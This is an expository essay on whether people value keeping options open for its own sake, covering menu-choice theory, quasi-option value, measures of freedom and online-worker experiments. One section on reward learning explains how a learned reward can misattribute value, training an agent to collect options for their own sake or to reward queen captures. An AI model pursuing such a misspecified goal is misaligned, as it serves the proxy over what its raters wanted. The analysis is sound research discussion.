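# Do people value keeping options open for its own sake, and can reward learning detect it?

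## What it means to value an open option

People often give something up now so that a choice stays available later. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, describe a student who cannot decide between becoming a programmer and becoming a poet, and so keeps taking classes in both majors. This takes time, and the student may become proficient in both fields without becoming expert in either. Travellers who buy refundable tickets and tenants who accept a higher rent for a shorter lease pay extra money to keep their options open.

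Economists study this behaviour as a choice between menus, which are sets of options from which a person will choose later. Someone has a preference for flexibility if they strictly prefer a larger menu to each of the smaller menus it combines. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, used the phrase more broadly, for anyone who finds a menu at least as good as every part of it. The strict version matters more for evidence, because only a person who strictly prefers the larger menu will pay for it. Their willingness to pay is the most they would give up to get or keep it. These definitions don't specify a motive, and at least six different motives could explain the same payment.

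### Six motives

Economists usually start from uncertainty about future tastes. The student may not know whether programming or poetry will appeal more in three years, and so keeps both available until that becomes clear. Kreps proved that people who rank menus in a certain way choose as if they were unsure of their future tastes. The theorem describes their choices and doesn't establish whether they are actually unsure.

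Uncertainty about the world gives people a similar reason to keep options open, even when their tastes are settled. The student may be sure of preferring programming and still worry that the jobs will disappear. Barberà and Grodal (2011), in *Preference for flexibility and the opportunities of choice*, model a person who draws up a shortlist now, knowing that some of the items may be gone by the time they make the final choice. Whether people are unsure about their tastes or about the world, the open option has instrumental option value, meaning that it is valuable because it may turn out to be the best one.

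Option-loss aversion is a dislike of losing options. Shin and Ariely distinguish it from a desire for flexibility, in which people enjoy having the right to choose for its own sake. On their account, a person can feel pain when an option closes even if they took no pleasure in having it open, much as people grow attached to things they own. For example, a student with this aversion might not choose to add poetry to a programming degree, but might be unable to drop it if it were already included.

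Anticipated regret is the expected pain of learning that another choice would have turned out better. Keeping an option open can protect against that pain, although theories of regret also allow that having more options can give people more to regret.

Choice autonomy means making a choice oneself instead of having someone or something else make it. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, study the desire for choice autonomy apart from any practical benefit of deciding. Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, found this desire in general population samples in nine countries, with stark differences between countries. The preference can also be negative, as some people pay to avoid making the decision themselves.

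The remaining motive is intrinsic option value, which is what an open option is worth to a person apart from any chance that they will use it. All six motives may also compete with commitment, which means deliberately giving up options, as when the student drops poetry to stop being distracted by it.

Philosophers disagree about whether an open option can really have value of this last kind. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, illustrates the idea with insurance. If freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, then a choice between buying insurance and skipping it is better than compulsory insurance, even for a person who would buy the policy anyway. Gustafsson then adds a third option, the same policy free of charge, and derives a contradiction:

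- Every rational person prefers the free policy to the other two options. Adding those two to a menu that holds only the free policy therefore does not make the freedom on offer more valuable. (Amartya Sen's example of such a pointless addition is a second car much like the first, but with a defective gearbox.) Nor can adding options make it less valuable. So {free} offers freedom exactly as good as {free, buy, skip}.
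- The menu {free, buy, skip} offers freedom at least as good as {buy, skip}, which in turn offers better freedom than {buy}.
- It follows that {free} offers better freedom of choice than {buy}. But each of these menus has a single option, and neither offers any freedom of choice at all.

Gustafsson responds by denying that freedom of choice has intrinsic value, but someone who believes it does can reject one of the other premises instead. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, for example, holds that even a clearly worse option can add to the value of a choice. The dispute matters less for the study of human preferences, because Gustafsson's argument concerns what is valuable, and people may well value freedom of choice for its own sake even if he is right.

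### Two dishes

A restaurant example shows how to calculate how much of what someone pays to keep an option open is explained by uncertainty. Dish A is worth 10 to a diner in one mood and 4 in another, and the values are reversed for dish B. The diner must choose a menu in the morning, before knowing which mood they will be in at dinner. If the two moods are equally likely, the menu {A} is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7, and so is {B}. The menu {A, B} is worth 10, because the diner can order whichever dish suits the mood. Having the second dish available is therefore worth 3, and all of that value is instrumental.

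The gain from having both dishes, compared with the better single dish, shrinks as the diner becomes surer of their mood. If *p* is the probability of the mood for A, then {A} is worth 4 + 6*p* and {B} is worth 10 − 6*p*, so the gain is 6 times the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. It is 3 when *p* is 0.5, 0.6 when *p* is 0.9, and 0 when the diner is certain.

Uncertainty about supply can make an extra option valuable, just as uncertainty about mood can. Suppose A is always worth 10 and B is always worth 4, but the kitchen runs out of A on half of all evenings. The menu {A} is then worth 5 on average, because the diner gets nothing half the time. The menu {A, B} is worth 7, so adding B is worth 2 even to a diner who would never order it while A was available.

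Suppose the diner knows the mood and that the kitchen has plenty of A. The option is then worth 0, so a diner who still pays for the larger menu has some other motive. Regret is an unlikely motive, since the diner already knows which dish will turn out better. Small changes to the story distinguish the remaining motives. A diner who is certain to order A but would pay to add B to the menu shows intrinsic option value. One who would pay nothing to add B, but would pay to stop the restaurant from removing it, shows option-loss aversion. Finally, if a friend offers to order from the same menu and will certainly order A, dinner is the same either way, so a diner who pays to order in person shows a preference for choice autonomy.

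### Waiting for information

The diner learns what they are in the mood for before having to order. Environmental economists studied the same situation in decisions that cannot be undone. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's paper on investment under uncertainty introduced what economists now call quasi-option value, the gain from delaying an irreversible step until information arrives.

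The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its handbook on cost-benefit analysis and the environment, explains the idea with a forest that people can either preserve or clear for farming. The numbers here are invented. Farming brings 5 now and 10 later. The standing forest brings 2 now and, with equal odds, either 20 or 2 later, depending on what its plants contain. Clearing at once yields 15 and preserving for good yields 2 + 11 = 13 on average, so clearing is better if the owner must commit now. But the owner can also wait to find out what the plants contain, and clear the forest only if it would bring 2. That plan yields 2 + ½ × 20 + ½ × 10 = 17 on average. Quasi-option value is the gain from waiting over the better of the two immediate commitments, here 17 − 15 = 2.

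The gain depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and learning together. If the owner already knew the forest's worth, there would be nothing to wait for. If the owner could restore a cleared forest at no cost, the best plan would be to farm now and replant if the news was good, which yields 20. If no news ever came, waiting would yield no more than 13. The original argument also assumes that news arrives whatever the owner does, which Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call independent learning. If the owner could find out what the forest held only by cutting into it, waiting would teach the owner nothing.

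An owner who waits for these reasons need not value open options in themselves, because only the yields of forest and farm enter the calculation. The OECD therefore does not count quasi-option value as a component of a forest's value. Quasi-option value measures the difference between deciding well and deciding as if delay were impossible. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that when the choice is all or nothing, quasi-option value cannot exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. If there is nothing to learn, it is zero. So as long as useful news might still arrive, a person's reluctance to take an irreversible step is weak evidence that they value open options intrinsically.

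### Learning a reward from people

Machine learning researchers face a related problem when they try to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an artificial agent passes through a series of states, takes an action in each, and receives a number called a reward. The reward function assigns a number to each state or action. Training pushes the agent towards behaviour with the highest expected total reward, usually with some discount on later rewards.

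For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a good rule by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples. In reward learning, an algorithm instead infers the rule from people's behaviour, comparisons or ratings.

To learn a reward from behaviour, an algorithm searches for a reward function under which a person's demonstration of a task scores better than the alternatives. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many other kinds of evidence can be interpreted in the same way, such as someone switching a robot off, or a pair of shoes that someone must have deliberately aligned. In each case they treat the person as roughly rational but fallible, choosing from a set of options with a probability that rises exponentially with the reward of the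 option chosen. This scheme assigns reward to courses of action. It uses the set of options only to interpret the choice, and has no separate term for how much a person likes having a larger set.

Comparisons help where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot perform it. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of one person's feedback sufficed for most of the tasks. To turn the answers into rewards they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total rewards along two paths, the probability that a person prefers path 1 is

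*P*(1 over 2) = exp(*R*₁) / [exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(*R*₁ − *R*₂))].

This is a logistic function of the difference in total reward. Equal totals give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. The Elo system in chess works in much the same way, predicting who will win from the gap between two players' ratings. The algorithm adjusts the rewards until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded answers as closely as possible.

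Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how developers use the same formula to train language models, with the user's prompt as the state and the model's response as the action. They also note that adding the same amount to every reward changes no prediction, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling many people's answers produces a single score that depends on the sampling and the fitting method, and that score should not be treated as a neutral human preference. If some raters value making their own choices and others would pay to avoid it, the score combines both preferences into one number.

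### Two questions

It is hard to tell from a payment alone whether someone values an option intrinsically or is unsure what they will want. A diner who pays 0.3 to have B on the menu may have a 5% doubt about their mood and place no intrinsic value on options, or may have no doubt and value the option itself at 0.3. A payment of 3.5 at even odds seems to exceed what uncertainty can explain, but only if the observer has the values right. If the better dish were worth 11 in each mood, the whole 3.5 would be instrumental. Outside the laboratory, observers seldom know either the odds or the values. Freundt and colleagues consider it infeasible to identify the intrinsic value of choosing from observational or survey data, because people differ in what they expect to gain from a choice. They instead offer an indifference set, a menu whose options the person values equally, so that choosing well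 brings no material gain.

A learned reward function can capture a preference for open options only if the algorithm's description of a state includes those options. Suppose a rater watches two clips that both end with the diner eating A, and prefers the clip in which B was also available. If the description covers only the food on the plate, both clips get the same total reward, so the formula predicts that the rater is equally likely to choose either one and treats the preference as noise. If the description includes the menu, the algorithm can attach reward to the larger menu, and it will do so whatever the rater's motive was. A rater who only thought that the diner's mood might change would then have helped to train an agent that collects options for their own sake.

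Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe the same error in chess. A player who cares only about winning may often prefer sequences of play in which the opponent's queen is captured, because a win is then more likely. An algorithm that ignores this expectation can end up rewarding the capture itself. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, raise a different difficulty with the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". The instruction concerns what remains possible, so an agent can obey it without ever going back, but an ordinary reward function scores what happens.

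## What choices between menus can and cannot reveal

Imagine an observer who sees which menu a diner picks in the morning, but never learns the diner's mood at dinner or what they order. Since a second dish is worth nothing to a diner who is sure of their mood, one who strictly prefers {A, B} to both {A} and {B} chooses as if they might end up wanting either. Kreps built the 1979 theorem on this observation. It applies to anyone whose ranking of menus meets three conditions:

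- They can rank any two menus, and their rankings do not run in circles.
- They never find a menu worse because it has more options.
- If adding some dishes to a menu brings them no gain, adding the same dishes to a longer version of that menu brings no gain either.

Such a person ranks menus as if they had a list of possible future tastes, found the best option on the menu under each taste, and added up the values. The condition about longer menus rules out some preferences for more options, such as those of a diner who does not care whether a menu has one dish or two but feels that three dishes make a real choice. This diner gains nothing when B is added to {A} but does gain when B is added to {A, C}. Uncertainty about taste can't explain that, because if B doesn't beat A under any taste, putting C on the menu will not make B useful.

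Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended the theorem to menus that include lotteries, such as a coin toss between two dishes. In the version of their model that later work uses most, the value of a menu *M* is

*V*(*M*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × max *u*(*d*, *s*),

where the sum runs over the possible tastes *s*, *p*(*s*) is the probability of each taste, and the maximum is over the options *d* in the menu. The number *u*(*d*, *s*) is what option *d* is worth to someone with taste *s*. The restaurant example applied this formula to two equally likely moods.

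This formula needs stronger conditions than Kreps's. Very small changes to a menu must not overturn a strict preference, a requirement that Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) had to strengthen in a corrigendum. The formula also needs a condition called independence. Suppose a diner prefers menu *M* to menu *N*, and a coin toss will decide whether they get the menu they picked or some third menu. The toss affects both choices in the same way, so they should still pick *M*. Dekel and colleagues defend independence as a standard for rational choice, not as a finding about real diners. They also show that if extra options can make a menu worse, some tastes enter the sum with a minus sign. Models of temptation use this to describe a dieter who would rather not find cake on the menu.

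### Likely tastes and strong tastes

The formula separates how likely a taste is from how strong it is, but choices between menus don't reveal the two separately. Two diners, Ida and Tom, illustrate this. Ida is the diner from the restaurant example. Tom is fairly sure he'll be in the mood for A, but in the other mood he wants B very badly.

| | Chance of mood 1 | Value of A and B in mood 1 | Chance of mood 2 | Value of A and B in mood 2 |
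|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 50% | 10 and 4 | 50% | 4 and 10 |
| Tom | 80% | 6.25 and 2.5 | 20% | 10 and 25 |

Both of them value {A} at 7, {B} at 7 and {A, B} at 10, so they would make the same choices between these menus and would each pay 3 to add the missing dish. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, gives the general method. One can replace the probabilities with any others, as long as none is zero, and multiply the values under each taste by the old probability divided by the new one. Every menu keeps its value, because only the product of a taste's probability and the values under it enters the sum. Dekel and colleagues conclude that the probabilities in their model are meaningless on their own.

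Tom's payment for B doesn't prove that he has a motive other than the chance of wanting it. Menu choices can't establish that this chance is small, and even if it is, a strong enough craving would justify the payment.

When people bet on the weather, observers can work out how likely they think rain is, because a euro is worth the same to them whether or not it rains. Dekel and colleagues suggest using money similarly here, assuming that a diner's mood changes what they want to eat but not how much they value money. Suppose the restaurant gives a refund of 1 to anyone who orders B. In the morning, this refund is worth 0.5 to Ida, who expects to order B half the time, and 0.2 to Tom. The menu of A and refunded B is therefore worth 10.5 to her and 10.2 to him, though they agreed on every menu without refunds. Dekel and colleagues only sketched the idea and left the conditions it requires to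 later research.

A person may also prefer a larger menu because some options might become unavailable. Barberà and Grodal proved that this worry could produce any complete ranking that places each menu above the smaller menus it contains. Without further assumptions about how options disappear, an observer can learn nothing from the ranking about how much the person likes each option. If each option survives or disappears independently of the others, the theory rules out many rankings, and an observer can learn something about the person's tastes.

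### Valuing freedom itself

Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, describe a person who likes *x* better than *y* and ranks the menu {*x*, *y*} first, {*x*} second and {*y*} third. This person may care about having a choice, or may suspect that they will come to like *y* better or that *x* will be gone by the time they choose. The ranking is the same in each case, so it doesn't show which reason the person has.

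Economists have usually preferred instrumental explanations. Amartya Sen objected to this habit in a 1987 lecture, *Freedom of Choice*. In standard consumer theory, a shopper is just as well off if every bundle of goods except the one they buy becomes unavailable. Sen thought the shopper might have lost something real, and gave the example of fasting. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat equally little, but only the person who could have eaten is fasting. If the food disappears, the person fasting loses something, even though they were never going to eat it.

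Sen offers two ways of putting this into economic theory. One treats choosing as a valuable activity in its own right. The other includes what a person turned down in the description of what they get, so choosing *x* from a large set *S* and choosing *x* from a smaller set *T* are different outcomes, which Sen writes as *x*/*S* and *x*/*T*. Sen regards the difference between the two approaches as largely formal, but it matters more for separating motives, because a person could enjoy making choices without caring how many options they had, or the reverse.

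Economists normally expect someone who picks *x* from a large set to pick it again from a smaller set that contains it. Sen imagines a person who chooses to read *The Times* when other newspapers are available, but refuses to read it once the government bans the others. These choices are inconsistent under the ordinary description, which names only the option chosen. Sen's description also includes the rejected options, which makes the choices consistent, but it makes every other pattern consistent too, because no outcome ever appears in two different sets. An observer who lets an option's value depend on the whole menu in any way at all can explain all behaviour, and so learns nothing from it.

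Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, took a more restrictive approach. They asked how to rank menus purely by the freedom they offer, and started from three conditions. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, calls them indifference between no-choice situations, strict monotonicity and independence. In plain terms:

- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
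- A menu with two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom. (This differs from the coin-toss condition above, although it has the same name.)

The only ranking that meets these conditions is by number of options. {A} and {C} offer equal freedom, so adding B to both means {A, B} and {B, C} offer equal freedom. {B} and {D} also offer equal freedom, so adding C to both means {B, C} and {C, D} do too. {A, B} and {C, D} are therefore equal, and similar steps work for menus of any size. A longer menu offers more freedom than a shorter one because {A, B} ranks above {A}, and adding C to both means {A, B, C} ranks above {A, C}.

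Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this way of measuring freedom naive. It ignores how good the options are and how different they are, so a third brand of mineral water counts as adding as much freedom as a first bottle of wine. But it does provide a clean case for comparison, because a person who ranks menus by counting the options, and would do so even if they were completely certain about what they want, is about as pure an example of intrinsic option value as anyone could construct.

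### Counting dishes

Yet that person's choices fit the uncertainty model exactly. Take a restaurant with soup, curry and pie. Give the diner three possible tastes, one for each dish, and suppose that under each taste only the matching dish is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. The value of a menu is the sum of its best dish under each taste:

| Menu | Taste for soup | Taste for curry | Taste for pie | Sum |
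|---|---|---|---|---|
| {soup} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {curry} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {pie} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {soup, curry} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| {soup, pie} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| {curry, pie} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| {soup, curry, pie} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each taste contributes 1 if its favourite dish is on the menu and 0 if it is not, so the sum is the number of dishes on the menu. If each taste has probability ⅓, the expected value is a third of that number, which ranks the menus in the same order. A diner who has no idea which of the three dishes they will crave therefore always chooses the same menu as a diner who knows they will order soup but likes long menus. The construction works for any finite number of options.

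Few people care only about the length of a menu. A diner with settled tastes might value a menu mainly for its best dish but also add 0.3 for each dish available. If A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, this diner values {A} at 10.3 and {A, B} at 10.6. The uncertainty model can represent this diner too, by adding a set of minor tastes, each for a single dish, to the settled taste. An observer using that model would mistake the extra 0.3 for a slight doubt about wanting A.

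Measures of freedom that improve on counting options can run into the same difficulty. Klemisch-Ahlert proposed comparing the range that a set of options covers, so that adding a dish very similar to one already on the menu would add little or nothing. Suppose a diner judges menus by the gap in spiciness between the mildest dish and the hottest. Under the uncertainty model, a diner who is equally likely to want the hottest or the mildest dish available would value menus in proportion to the same gap. Klaus Nehring's *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* interprets a single theorem in both ways, as describing either a person's uncertainty about the future or the several aspects of their freedom.

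Menus with lotteries narrow things down, though mainly by showing which tastes an uncertain diner must have in mind. Dekel and colleagues make the point with a person who prefers longer menus. The tastes in the table above explain that ranking, but so do these:

| | Soup | Curry | Pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Taste 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Taste 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Any single dish now has a total value of 3, any two dishes have 5, and all three have 6. An experimenter can tell the two explanations apart by offering a menu with soup and a coin toss between curry and pie, then adding a coin toss between soup and curry. If the diner will want only one particular dish, whichever dish that turns out to be, the addition gains them nothing and the menu's value stays at 2. Under the tastes in this table, its value rises from 4.5 to 5, because a diner with taste 2 prefers the new toss to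 either of the other items.

Lotteries can also reveal a diner who values options for their own sake and counts a lottery as another option. In the model of Dekel and colleagues, adding a coin toss between soup and curry to a menu of both dishes doesn't make the menu more valuable, because the toss can never be better than both dishes. A diner who pays extra for the toss therefore has some motive besides uncertainty about their tastes. But people who value freedom need not count the toss as a third option, particularly if they can toss a coin themselves. Those who don't count it may remain indistinguishable from people who are unsure of their tastes.

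### Watching what people order

All of these ambiguities arise when an observer sees which menus people choose but not what they later choose from them. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Ahn and Sarver (2013) consider an observer who sees both how a person ranks menus and how often that person chooses each option from each menu. If the tastes people anticipate when ranking menus match the tastes they have when choosing from them, the two sets of data together identify how likely and how strong each taste is, apart from the choice of unit and a starting point for each taste.

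Ida and Tom, for example, both pay 3 to add B to a menu with only A. Over many dinners, Ida orders B half the time and Tom orders it a fifth of the time. These frequencies reveal how likely each diner is to use the option. Dividing the payment by the frequency gives the gain each time the diner uses it, which is 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 for Ida and 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 for Tom. Neither the payment nor the orders would be enough alone. The orders show how often a diner prefers B to A but not by how much.

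Two conditions connect the morning's choices with the evening's. The more important one here is that if adding B makes a menu strictly better, the diner must have some chance of ordering B from it. Under Ahn and Sarver's other assumptions, this is equivalent to what they call consequentialism, the condition that a person who would make the same choices with the same frequencies from two menus must value the menus equally. They also assume that extra options never make a menu worse, which sets aside temptation and regret.

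The other condition runs in the opposite direction. If a diner sometimes orders B, and not only to break a tie, then having B available must make the menu better. Without the exception for ties, the condition would fail for two identical bowls of soup, because a diner might take either bowl but would lose nothing if the waiter removed one.

A diner who pays to keep B on the menu and never orders it violates consequentialism. Ahn and Sarver write that such behaviour "suggests a pure preference for freedom of choice". But elsewhere in the same paper they suggest that a person who keeps a salad available and always orders steak may have been wrong to expect a taste for salad. Both explanations fit the same choices, and the formal model represents both as a person who chooses a menu as if they might later have a taste that never occurs when they order.

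It is also hard to establish in practice that someone never uses an option. An option that someone uses on 5% of occasions has about a 36% chance of going unused over 20 dinners, and it takes 59 dinners to bring that chance below 5%. Many sensible purchases go unused too. Most people who buy fire insurance, for example, never make a claim. Ahn and Sarver acknowledge that testing their conditions requires a great many observations, and that people may learn about their own tastes along the way, which would change their menu preferences.

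That learning can help to separate the explanations. A diner who pays to keep salad available because they overestimate their appetite for it should pay less as they see how rarely they eat it, especially if someone shows them a record of their choices. Someone who simply likes having salad on the menu has no reason to stop paying. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people can misjudge themselves for years, and a rare taste gives them few chances to learn. But if someone keeps paying after plenty of experience and with an accurate forecast of what they will eat, a mistake is a much less likely explanation.

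A person can pass the test and still value options intrinsically. Suppose Ida orders each dish half the time, as before, but also puts an intrinsic value of 0.3 on each available dish. She now pays 3.3 to add B. Her choices don't violate consequentialism, because she often orders B. An observer using Ahn and Sarver's method would divide 3.3 by 0.5 and conclude that she gains 6.6 from getting the right dish, when she really gains 6. The observer would mistake the intrinsic value for a slightly stronger taste. The test can reveal intrinsic value only through options that people hardly ever use.

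People also make the opposite mistake, sometimes ordering a dish in the evening that they would have paid nothing to have on the menu. Ahn and Sarver model this as a taste the person overlooked completely. Someone who overlooks some tastes and overestimates others might pay roughly the right amount for a long menu while being wrong about nearly every dish on it.

### Three tests

The most direct test is to look for people who pay for options they never use. The refund that separated Ida from Tom can strengthen this test, because its value depends on whether the diner expects to order the dish. Consider a diner who would pay 0.3 to have B on the menu, but at most 0.01 for a refund of 1 if they order it. If money is worth the same to them in every mood, they think the chance of ordering B is at most 1%. Uncertainty could then explain the 0.3 only if B brought a gain of at least 30 when they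 wanted it, which is three times the value of a good dinner. The refund should be small, since a large one would tempt the diner to order B for the money. Even a convincing result would leave other motives possible, since a diner who started with B on the menu may have paid because they hated to lose it.

Experimenters can also vary the uncertainty themselves and see how the payment changes. For a diner with Ida's tastes, having B as well as A is worth 6*q*, where *q* is the probability of wanting B. If having the option also has an intrinsic value of 0.3, the diner would pay 6*q* + 0.3, which is 5.1 when *q* is 0.8 and 1.5 when *q* is 0.2. A straight line through those points reaches 0.3 at *q* = 0, where the diner is certain not to want B.

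This works only if the experimenter knows the odds. Sadowski shows that outside events can reveal a person's beliefs when the events change how likely each taste is but not how strong it is. The paper's example is a retailer who expects high demand more often when consumer confidence is high. The method assumes that options have only instrumental value. Suppose the weather moves a diner's chance of wanting B between 80% and 20%, and the observer must infer those chances from the payments. With the extra 0.3 on each dish, the payments also fit a diner who has chances of 77% and 23%, gains 6.6 from the right dish, and places no intrinsic value on options.

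An experimenter can set the odds of an event more easily than the odds of a person's mood. In *A Theory of Subjective Learning*, Dillenberger, Lleras and colleagues (2014) consider a choice between two bets and a safe payment. One bet pays 1 if a certain event happens, the other pays 1 if it does not, and the safe option always pays ¾. Suppose the event has even odds. A person who will learn nothing before choosing should take the safe payment, so adding the two bets to the menu is worth nothing. A person who will learn whether the event happens can always pick the winning bet, so the larger menu is worth 1 and adding the bets is worth ¼. If a signal is right with probability *r*, the gain is zero until *r* reaches 75% and then rises as *r* − ¾. An experimenter could therefore give people a signal that is right 60% of the time, so that the bets add nothing, and see whether they still pay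 to have them on the menu. The payoffs are in units of value, so the experimenter would need to allow for attitudes to risk, and people would have to believe what they were told about the signal.

Dillenberger and colleagues use the same reasoning to suggest how a regulator might detect insider trading. An employee can accept company stock that they must hold for a while, or stock that they may sell at the market price before some scheduled news. If they expect no private information and no unscheduled public news, they should value the two equally. An employee who will give something up for the right to sell may therefore expect a tip. But an employee who merely dislikes restrictions would make the same choice, and the regulator would wrongly suspect them. Varying the information an employee could receive separates the two motives, since a preference for unrestricted stock that persists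 when no news can arrive does not come from inside knowledge.

The remaining test offers an indifference set, a group of options the person likes equally, so that choosing brings no material gain. Two dishes that a diner likes equally this morning may not qualify, because the diner could prefer one of them by evening. Two envelopes that each contain a ten-euro note are safer, because the notes are equally good whatever the person's tastes. The uncertainty model therefore predicts that people will pay nothing to add the second envelope, even though they might take it half the time. Someone who does pay may like having two envelopes or may like being the one who picks. Having a friend pick for them would help distinguish these motives. A refusal to pay is harder to interpret, because choice may matter to people only when they give up something significant, as in Sen's example, where the fast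 is valuable because the person turns down a meal.

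## Experiments in which people pay for larger or smaller menus

Some of the earliest laboratory evidence comes from *On Preference for Flexibility and Complexity Aversion*, by Sonsino and Mandelbaum (2001), who asked people to value portfolios of risky assets that contained different numbers of options. According to Dean and McNeill (2014), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice: an Experimental Analysis*, people valued a large menu more than a menu with only some of the same options. This does not establish a strict preference for flexibility, because people may simply have wanted one of the added options. Dean and McNeill tested a larger menu against each of its parts, and then compared people's payments with their use of the options.

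### A low target, a high target or both

In one experiment, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, added pairs of three-digit numbers. Each work session lasted up to 15 minutes and had its own pay contract. The low contract paid $0.20 for 20 correct sums, and the high contract paid $0.40 for 50. The flexible contract offered both targets, so a worker could stop at 20 or carry on to 50. Someone who didn't know how tired or bored they would be had a reason to want this contract.

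Each worker first worked one session under each contract, in random order. They then made many choices between two contracts, one of which came with a side payment of 1 to 50 cents. A worker who took the flexible contract even when the high contract came with an extra cent must have strictly preferred the flexible one. A random draw picked one of these choices to set the contract for a final session, which gave workers a reason to answer honestly.

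Of the 239 workers, 124 passed the attention checks. The others had turned down 50 cents for a contract that could never earn them that much, or had switched back and forth as the side payment rose. Among the 124, 35% strictly preferred the flexible contract to both of the others. Another 32% would pay to have one particular target but nothing more to have both, 19% were indifferent between all three contracts, and 9% gave contradictory answers. Only 6% preferred commitment, meaning they would pay to have a target taken away. If everyone had answered at random, either 6% or 17% would have appeared to want flexibility, depending on how one models random answers.

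Dean and McNeill also tried low targets of 15, 10 and 5 sums, and 48% of the workers strictly preferred flexibility at one or more of the four settings. Excluding workers who failed the attention checks did not create the preference for flexibility. With those workers included, 43% strictly preferred flexibility at the main setting.

There is little sign that workers wanted the low target only because they doubted they could finish 50 sums in time. Workers used most of the 15 minutes without reaching the target in just 5% of the sessions with a high target. Workers who had been too slow to finish 50 sums in at least one session wanted flexibility less often than the rest (17% against 39%).

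### Who used the extra target

Ahn and Sarver's consequentialism condition requires people to make at least some use of the options they pay for. Under the flexible contract, 37% of workers who would pay to add the low target to the high contract stopped at the low target, compared with 9% of those who would not pay. Of the workers who would pay to add the high target to the low contract, 77% reached it, compared with 42% of the rest. Conversely, 83% of the workers who stopped at the low target would pay to add it, and 71% of those who reached the high target would pay to add that one.

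Under the high contract, 45 of the 124 workers did not complete enough sums to earn anything, compared with only 17 under the flexible contract. This is good evidence that the extra, low target had instrumental value, because it gave many workers something worth doing.

The results are weaker evidence about any single worker's motives. Workers completed the sessions under the flexible contract before they were asked which contract they preferred. The data therefore show that people pay to keep options they have recently used, but not whether they later use the options they pay for. Each worker also made only one choice under the flexible contract, so Dean and McNeill had to pool workers with similar preferences and treat their choices as if one person had made them on many occasions.

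Of the 67 workers who would pay to add the low target, about 25 (37%) used it. This pooled rate hides the pattern that matters most for intrinsic option value, because it is consistent with two possibilities. Each of the 67 might feel like stopping early in 37% of sessions, in which case uncertainty explains every payment. Or 25 of them might always stop early and the other 42 never do, in which case 42 people would pay for an option they never use.

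The size of the payments gives a rough check on whether instrumental value can explain them. Workers would pay 3.9 cents on average to add the low target, and 24% of them used it. Ahn and Sarver's method of dividing the payment by the frequency of use gives a gain of about 16 cents per use. Workers without the low target could always stop and earn nothing, so adding it could gain them at most 20 cents less the effort of doing 20 sums. Instrumental value can therefore explain the average payment if workers valued that effort at less than about 4 cents. This condition is fairly strict, so another motive may also have contributed, although a few careless answers could easily shift such a small average.

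### Adding uncertainty

In a second experiment, Dean and McNeill changed how much workers knew about the high target. It still paid $0.40, but it required 30 sums in an easy version and 70 in a hard version. In a random version, the computer chose between 30 and 70 with equal odds after the worker had picked a contract but before the work began. Someone who would always do 30 sums for the higher pay, but never 70, would choose the high target in the easy version and the low target in the hard one. In the random version, they need a contract with both targets so that they can choose the high one if it requires 30 sums and the low one if it requires 70.

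Of the 149 workers in this experiment, 61 passed the stricter attention checks. Of those 61, 41% strictly preferred flexibility under the random contract, compared with 23% under the easy contract and 16% under the hard one. Because the same people answered all the questions, the extra uncertainty is the most plausible cause of the increase.

The experiment shows that uncertainty raises the demand for flexibility, but it does not show how much demand would remain without it. A worker who knows that the target is 70 sums may still be unsure how they will feel about doing them. The 16% and 23% who wanted flexibility under fixed targets could include people who were unsure how they would feel, people who like having two targets, and people who answered carelessly. To separate these groups, an experimenter would need to know what each worker expected to do.

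### Asking people what they expect to choose

Coutts and Toussaert (2025), in *Beliefs about Choice Reversals*, designed a study to answer this question. Participants decide how much tedious work to do in a week's time, from 10 to 100 screens of sliders to drag to given positions. They also state the probability that they will choose each of the ten amounts when the day comes. They then build two menus for that day. One starts empty, and each option after the first costs a penny to add. The other starts with all ten options, and each costs a penny to remove.

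In a pilot with 58 people, 45% paid to add options, 36% paid to remove them, and 16% did both. Of those who paid to add options, 12% were certain what they would choose, compared with 34% of those who did not. The uncertainty model predicts this difference, although the two groups had about the same number of possible amounts in mind on average, 2.8 and 2.9. People gave the options they added an average probability of about 44%.

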